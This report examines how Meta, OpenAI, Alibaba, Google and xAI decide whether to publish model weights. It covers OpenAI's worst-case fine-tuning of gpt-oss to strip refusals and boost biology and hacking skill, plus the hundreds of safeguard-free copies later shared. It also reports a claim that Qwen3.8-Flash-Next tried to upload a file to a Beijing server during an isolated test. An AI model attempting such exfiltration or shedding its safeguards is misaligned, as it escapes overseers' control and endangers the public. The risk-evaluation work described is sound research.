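Meta reorganised its AI work that summer. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. On 30 July, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for AI that surpasses human ability and serves individual users. He wrote that such systems would create new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*).

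Zuckerberg said that Meta would continue to open some of its work, which was consistent with his 2024 podcast remark. But he now presented safety as a reason to limit openness, after arguing a year earlier that openness improved safety. He did not say which capability would keep a model closed, so the statement committed Meta to very little.

On an earnings call the same day, he also gave a commercial reason. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and Meta had to consider whether publishing them would mainly help competitors. He mentioned safety concerns about superintelligence as well.

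### How Meta rewrote its framework in 2026

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched the first Muse model. The new framework adds a category of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It also changes the conditions for each risk level and its consequences.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
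|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: continue only with sufficient safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant uplift: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
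| Moderate or lower | No significant uplift: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The conditions became stricter. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if other models could play the same part. One cyber scenario used to require a break-in at a fully patched organisation with the best available security. The new version requires only security that is typical for the target, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

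Meta's new rules replace "stop" and "do not release" with instructions to proceed with mitigations, which sounds weaker. The change matters less for high-risk models, because the old rules already let Meta release one after reducing its risk to moderate. It matters more at the critical level, where Meta used to promise to pause first and now considers whether it has enough safeguards to continue.

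Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide whether an outcome is new enough to include. The baseline is now what people could achieve without general-purpose AI, so earlier model releases no longer make an outcome ineligible. Meta did not apply this change to uplift studies, where the comparison group can still use existing AI models.

The new testing rules are much more specific for open releases. Meta promises to train the model further in dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the most it could do. It will also test safeguards against people who can retrain the model. Its cybersecurity tests, for example, start with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and blocks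 that deployment until it has run more realistic tests. A model intended for download must also take these tests after fine-tuning.

These rules could make it very difficult to publish a high-risk model, because Meta cannot rely on filters or account bans to reduce the risk from downloaded weights. One of Meta's example standards for biological risks requires safe answers to 80% of harmful requests in ordinary testing and 40% under typical attacks. A downloaded copy might fail that standard after brief retraining. If Meta applies its own rule about attackers who can retrain a model, few high-risk models should qualify for open release with current methods.

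Meta's 2025 framework stated that the company intended to continue releasing models openly. Meta removed that sentence from the 2026 version without mentioning the removal in the change log. The 2026 version describes sharing weights as beneficial but doesn't commit to continuing open releases.

### Muse: closed first, partly open later

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards applied to open and closed models, and that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks. According to a summary in PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, the model's safety report identified elevated chemical and biological risks, which led Meta to add safeguards before release.

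| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Open, under Meta's own licence with commercial limits |

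Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It also reported Zuckerberg's statement that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer, who was in charge of building the models, could also approve them as safe enough to deploy.

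Meta trained Glimmer partly by having it imitate Muse Spark's predictions. In a brief safety statement reported by Verdict, Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed it for open-weight release in all relevant categories. That is the right kind of assessment, but readers need the results to judge Meta's claim. The full framework may not have applied to Glimmer. It covers models likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a dangerous field, models comparable to one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, and models whose training passes a very high computing threshold. A small model derived from Muse Spark could fall outside all three groups.

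Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, about nine weeks after promising it. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch, the software project whose tools Meta recommended for customising it, titled its post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), which confirms that this was the model Meta had named in August. In *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Ars Technica had understood the promise to mean the next few weeks.

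Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Meta said it had also evaluated the model under another renamed framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. The model card gives detailed results, and Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

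Meta made the weights public before it published the full report. In its April framework, Meta had promised to publish such reports "in a timely manner" with a release and to update them when a closed model became open. A short delay may fit that wording, but outside reviewers would learn of any serious problem in the report too late to stop the release.

The extra safety training is also a safeguard built into the model, which Meta encouraged developers to customise with its fine-tuning tools. The most important evaluation results are therefore how the model behaves after someone has tried to retrain it and whether Meta rated its chemical and biological risk as high before adding safeguards.

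Meta has made no similar promise for its newest models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It launched the more capable Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, three days before Muse Spark Open.

### Safety and commercial explanations

Wang said in October that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). There is some evidence that safety mattered. Zuckerberg said in 2024, well before Meta had a closed model family to sell, that a large jump in capability might make openness unsafe. The chemical and biological findings for Muse Spark would also be a good reason to keep its weights private.

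By August 2026, AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, according to Fortune (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited these incidents when he questioned whether Meta or anyone else could control much more capable systems. His objection also applies to closed models, because a developer can lose control of a system on its own servers.

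The commercial explanation has more direct support. Zuckerberg raised the risk of helping competitors in July 2025. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reports that Meta's new lab prioritised models it could keep proprietary and charge for. This removed one of the main reasons Zuckerberg had given for openness in 2024, which was that Meta did not depend on selling access.

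Competing open-weight models also weaken the safety case for closing Muse Spark. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis found that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models of the same period, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, so people who wanted a strong model without monitoring could already download one. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so Muse Spark could still have added some danger. Meta would need specific evidence of that danger to justify withholding the model on marginal-risk grounds.

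The sequence of releases is harder to explain by safety alone. Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed in April, called version 1.1 a significant upgrade in July, and released the weights of a version of 1.2 in October. If capability had been the main obstacle, the later model should have been harder to release. Better safeguards could explain the change, but only if they still work after the model is retrained. The commercial explanation is simpler. By October Meta had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder to sell, so it gave up less by releasing a version of 1.2.

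Commercial competition can also explain why Meta returned to open weights. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted lower barriers for American open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Kitson suggests that Meta also had the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models in mind. The exemptions seem a weaker motive for releasing Muse Spark Open, because they do not cover models with systemic risk and the model's licence restricts commercial use.

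Zuckerberg's stated philosophy does not settle whether Meta will release Muse Wonder's weights. In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with Glimmer, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that AI is too dangerous to distribute widely. But he also describes distribution through free and paid services that Meta would run. Billions of people could use Muse Wonder through these services while Meta alone held its weights.

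Commercial interests therefore explain the timing of Meta's decisions better than safety does, although safety may have influenced which models Meta was willing to publish and how it prepared them. The safety explanation would be much stronger if there were evidence that Meta had approved a model for hosting but rejected it for download after a retraining test. Wang's general remark about security and performance is compatible with either explanation.

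## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the model with its safeguards trained away

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers had trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

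### A promise and two delays

OpenAI returned to open weights after the Chinese company DeepSeek had great success with its open models in January 2025. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been on the wrong side of history (Fortune, 2025). On 31 March, he promised an open-weight model with reasoning abilities within months (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*).

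The promise came with a safety condition. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Altman wrote that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as it would any other model, and would do "extra work" because people would modify this one after release. He did not say what that work would be.

OpenAI first planned to release the model in June. It missed that date because, Altman said, the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", which Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported without further detail. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the release again without giving another date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, according to Gizmodo (2025). Aidan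 Clark, who led the research, also said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

The second delay lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI released the model a little over four months after promising it, which fit "the coming months" but missed both of its more specific dates. Altman said at the launch that OpenAI wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and to have the world build on American technology "based on democratic values".

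The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. It runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match the protection on its hosted services.

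### Why OpenAI trained its own model to comply

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this tests the wrong version, since a determined attacker will retrain the model first. In their tests, gpt-oss scored about zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained it further, it scored above their estimate for human experts.

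The researchers, all at OpenAI, called their version of worst-case fine-tuning "malicious fine-tuning". They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, while keeping its general abilities intact. They then trained it on specialist material to raise its skill in biology or hacking, producing a separate model for each field. They kept both models private and described the training only in general terms.

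How much such a test can rule out depends on how capable an attacker it imitates. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This is a strong attacker, and OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could have matched at the time.

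The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices enough real help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

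OpenAI had judged its hosted reasoning model o3 to be below the High threshold in biology, but three weeks before the gpt-oss release it treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. OpenAI could still offer ChatGPT Agent to the public because it ran the service itself, but it would not be running downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. The results of their four main tests follow.

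| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find outside the field | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
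| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together. A strong individual expert scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested beat that. For the two laboratory tests, the score is that of an expert who outscored 80% of the group.

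The fine-tuned model was very good at answering written questions about biology but noticeably worse than good experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters a lot under OpenAI's definition of High, because a novice trying to make a pathogen would need to notice and fix mistakes in the laboratory, and a model that can't diagnose them would often leave the novice stuck. The tests only approximate this situation, since none of them involved a novice attempting laboratory work.

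SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. Across four automated tests, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand and gave it longer design tasks, and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

Reports of the Tacit Knowledge result differ. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3, OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first, and Zhang puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind o3. This may be partly because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released one. The difference hardly matters, because some of these tests have margins of error several points wide, but it does mean that "below o3" describes the overall pattern and not every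 score.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology collections. To test whether the halving had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained refusals out of both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology. Halving the data evidently did not make the model less capable in biology, though removing the whole subject might.

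### The hacking results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover hidden text. It trained the model on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack.

Fine-tuning barely helped. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. No model, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web browsing also helped little, as the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts and found helpful information online in only 4%.

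Real attackers can keep trying until something works, so the researchers estimated how far repetition would take the model. They fitted this formula to its results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If p is 10%, a user would need 14 attempts for a 75% chance of at least one success when α is 1, and about 170 when α is 0.5.

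The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would be much more likely to get caught long before the 367th.

### From scores to a decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion relied largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The fine-tuned model was usually weaker than o3 on the same tests, so it should be below High too. This reasoning is sound as long as OpenAI classified o3 correctly and the tests cover the skills that matter.

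OpenAI also considered marginal risk, which it weighed more heavily than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after release. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, but not much. On three of the four main tests, all except TroubleshootingBench, another open model already came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

This conclusion became easier to reach while OpenAI was still testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger. After Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model itself any safer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding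 little risk over the last, could bring open models to High, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The comparison was also uneven, mostly in ways that raised gpt-oss's scores relative to its rivals'. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what someone could do by misusing them. If it had treated all the models alike, the comparison would probably have shown gpt-oss adding even less to what misusers could already do.

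OpenAI made its decision to release gpt-oss much easier to check than its GPT-2 decision. It had written down a threshold, said in March which framework it would apply, and published the test results with the weights. The threshold still left room for judgement, since no single score determines whether help to a novice is "meaningful". Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both adopted similar tests in 2026.

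### What the outside reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method before release. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tools, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations in total and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones.

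Some changes affected the evidence. The researchers added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, where the model had been weakest, and updated an outdated virology test. They created TroubleshootingBench because ProtocolQA uses published procedures that a model might have seen in training. For it, scientists wrote up procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The researchers also tried stronger supporting software for the hacking tests and reported separately how often the model had failed because it refused. Other changes only made the paper clearer, for example about what a poorly funded attacker could afford.

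OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- Reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating it in the rest.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and said that removing it would leave a major gap.
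- They proposed a combined score in which an open model answers whatever a closed model refuses, to see whether a misuser could profit from having both. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless in themselves, so the score would reveal little.

The second refusal could have affected the outcome, because keeping ProtocolQA as a requirement made High harder to reach, and gpt-oss fell short of experts on that test. But gpt-oss also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so the conclusion does not depend on ProtocolQA alone. The third reply is less satisfying, because closed models do refuse openly malicious requests, and a misuser would turn to an open model in those cases.

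Eight other recommendations, all less urgent, are not listed among the changes or the explained refusals. The reviewers influenced the method but had no say in whether OpenAI published the weights.

### How long the result stays valid

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why someone else might get better performance from the model. Their specialist training data was fairly small and had gaps, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model a simple set of tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing a task among several AI agents or by adding professional security software. They also did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

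The hacking result looks more fragile than the biology result. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long its tools would take, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Better supporting software can correct some of these errors without changing the weights. In biology, the remaining weakness was practical judgement, which an attacker would probably find harder to supply.

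The test simulated an attacker using the methods of mid-2025, but people can keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years. A later attacker could use cheaper computing and have a much stronger model write the training examples, so the finding that gpt-oss is below High has become less certain with time. The finding also matters less, because an attacker in 2026 has little reason to use gpt-oss when stronger open-weight models are available.

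The test also assumed a skilled, well-funded team of attackers, while the High threshold concerns help to novices. The researchers treated this difference as a safety margin, since a novice could not have assembled their training data. But a skilled team could train the model once and post it for novices to download, so the margin is smaller than it looks.

Zhang reports a broader difficulty with tests meant to rule out danger. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that, for its own closed models, clearly ruling out that they had reached the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with existing methods. OpenAI could clear gpt-oss with some confidence because the model was visibly bad at several necessary tasks, but a developer loses this evidence as its models improve.

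### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, objected that OpenAI had been too cautious. It noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed models such as GPT-5, which launched two days after gpt-oss. Meta was meanwhile holding back Behemoth. The commentary described an unspoken agreement among developers to openly release only models that trail the frontier, and warned of "digital feudalism", in which everyone else has to rent the best AI from a few companies.

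The commentary argued that people who depend on a hosted model cannot inspect it properly, adapt it freely or keep their data from its owner. If the best models become essential to the economy, this dependence gives their owners a great deal of control. The commentary held that only strong evidence of harm could justify giving them that control, and that in 2025 the evidence was weak, because experts disagreed about the main catastrophic risks and the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. Others could also reduce the danger without closing the models. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and software makers can fix vulnerabilities.

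OpenAI required gpt-oss to stay below High and wanted to avoid a large advance in what open models could do in biology. It had not said that open models must trail closed ones, but a company that applies both conditions will nearly always publish models that are behind the frontier, so the objection is a fair description of the result.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticised the same decision from the opposite side. They thought the approach seemed sensible but rested on "a moving target", because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with whatever else was available, under rules it had written and applied itself. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The three authors wanted common standards that become stricter as models become more capable, and perhaps, in future, to restrict some weights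 to verified users. They also argued that caution protects openness, since one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

The two sides agree in part, since the AI Frontiers commentary accepted that governments could require outside evaluations before a release and have developers document their decision. They differ over what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The commentary would allow publication unless someone establishes an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The precautionary view puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, because a mistaken publication, unlike a mistaken refusal to publish, cannot be corrected later.

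Events have since weakened one of the commentary's premises. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The advantage to a criminal with unrestricted access would be far from negligible. But a model this capable also gives more power to the company that controls it, and organisations without access have a harder time defending themselves. Both the case for keeping such weights private and the concern about who holds them have grown stronger since 2025.

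### After the release

In its launch post, OpenAI said that gpt-oss offered "the same safety standards" as its recent closed models. This was mostly accurate for the unmodified model. On OpenAI's own tests, both sizes refused prohibited requests and resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. They were worse at obeying a service's operator over its users, so a business that relies on written instructions to restrict the model gets weaker protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. In one test where a user tried to talk the model into breaking the operator's rule, the larger model followed the rule 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

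OpenAI also launched a public competition to find flaws in the models, with prizes totalling $500,000. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that it rewarded only "novel" vulnerabilities. The competition opened when the models were released, so its results could help only later models and people building defences.

Others soon removed the models' refusals, as OpenAI had assumed they would. By the time Özcan and colleagues wrote their article, hundreds of versions without safeguards were available. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, which was about how much harm such a version could do.

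### What gpt-oss-safeguard added

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text as acceptable or unacceptable (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An ordinary safety filter learns fixed categories from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a company writes its own policy in plain language, and the model reads that policy each time and explains its decision, so the company can change its rules without retraining the model. OpenAI developed the models with the chat platform Discord, the safety company SafetyKit and ROOST, a group that builds open safety tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

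OpenAI reported that, in its own test, the models applied several policies at once more accurately than its much larger GPT-5 reasoning model. It also acknowledged that a filter trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that running a reasoning model on every message may be too slow or expensive (TechInformed summarises both points). *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, tested the smaller version against a range of attempts to get round safety rules and found that it did better than Meta's LlamaGuard filter but worse than the paper's own method, which trains a model to draft an answer and check it before replying.

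In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. All this helps companies that want to run an open model responsibly but lack the staff to build a filter. Like any separate filter, though, it does not stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

### No general successor by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have announced or published another general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss. It hosts the models on its autumn 2026 release list, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of the company's new chip.

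A successor would be harder to approve by the same reasoning. In 2025, if an open model was weaker than o3, that was good evidence that it was below High, because o3 itself was below High. OpenAI's best closed models have now passed that level, so an open model could be much weaker than them and still be too dangerous to publish under the framework. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

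## Alibaba, Google and xAI: opening smaller or older models

Like Meta since 2026, Alibaba, Google and xAI publish some weights but usually keep their strongest current model on their own servers. Alibaba and Google mostly publish models smaller than the ones they sell. xAI publishes models that it used to sell and has since replaced. The capability gap between a developer's published models and its best one works as a safety margin only if the developer decides how large the gap has to be, and none of the three appears to have done so.

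### Which Qwen models are open

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, publishes its models under the name Qwen. Many of the model names include two sizes. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them at a time, so it takes less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all of its parameters. "Max" marks the largest model of a generation.

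| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | September 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Spring 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Summer 2026 | Open, under a custom licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed |
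| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | Open, under Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba has changed which of its models it releases openly several times. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported that the company kept the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max closed while releasing the weights of smaller models that also handle images. In February 2026, it began the next generation by releasing the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which it also called Qwen3.5-Plus (Alibaba, 2026). It then kept the next Plus model, Qwen3.6-Plus, closed. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days*, the company wanted more revenue from business customers.

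That summer Alibaba instead published the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranked it fifth among all models, and second among open ones, on a widely used index of general ability. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max under a restrictive custom licence and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as eWeek reported in *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

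Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max, which had open weights, but not for Qwen3-Max, which was also closed, so Alibaba has returned to an earlier practice.

Alibaba has a good record of carrying out the release plans it announces, partly because it announces them late. In August it announced the release time of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the Qwen4 design, on the day of release (TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026)). When it launched Qwen4-Max, it planned to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, which gave no dates. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed 18 days later. The Qwen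 team says more are coming, according to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026).

### What Alibaba has disclosed about safety

Alibaba signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code of Practice, so its releases have to be judged mainly on what it publishes with each model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that Alibaba had at first not published a technical report or model card for Qwen3.8-Max, or disclosed its training data or methods. People deciding whether to use one of the strongest open models had no document describing its safety tests and known limits.

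Alibaba said that for Qwen4-Max it kept training data for defensive cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. It said it also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Both steps are sensible, and they would carry over to a published model because they change the model itself. However, retraining could undo the safety training more easily than it could supply the missing attack skills. Defence and attack are also hard to separate fully in this field, since finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. A test of how well Qwen4-35B-A3B can hack after someone has fine-tuned it to do so would settle the matter.

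Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one incident does not establish why the model did this. Because the model is open, other researchers can check the claim by running it under the same conditions.

### Gemma beside Gemini

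Google keeps its main family, Gemini, on its own servers and publishes a separate family, Gemma, built with the same research and technology. Gemma models are much smaller and run on ordinary hardware. The largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters. Unlike xAI, which publishes its old products, Google does not release former Gemini models as Gemma.

Google's model card for Gemma 3 lists a broad range of intended uses, including writing, chatbots, summaries, extracting information from images, research and language learning. Google tested how the model handled material involving child abuse, other harmful content such as harassment and violence, and harmful stereotypes, using only English prompts. It ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for a model that people will download. The card reports large improvements over earlier Gemma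 models but gives no scores in its safety section.

When it launched Gemma 3, Google said that tests of its stronger models often inform its assessment of weaker ones. OpenAI later used the same reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Google also separately tested whether Gemma 3 could help someone make harmful substances, because the model was strong in science and mathematics, and judged the risk to be low. Those tests measured what the model knew, and Google did not report first retraining it to be as dangerous as possible.

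Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm. A model that reaches one needs stronger security and a review of its safeguards before wider deployment. The framework discusses weights mainly as something to protect from theft and has no separate threshold for publishing them. A model at a critical level would be hard to publish, since a reviewer would have to accept safeguards that any user could remove. The framework lets Google decide whether to publish models below those levels, such as a small Gemma.

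### Grok: promises with dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made unusually specific promises about open releases, usually through Musk's posts on X.

| Model | What Musk said | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024: xAI would open it | Published the weights within a week |
| Grok 2.5 | Early August 2025: xAI would open Grok 2 | Published the weights on 23 August |
| Grok 3 | 23 August 2025: open "in about 6 months" | No sign of the weights by December 2026 |
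| A Grok model with 0.5 trillion parameters | 2026: open by the end of the year | Not yet due |

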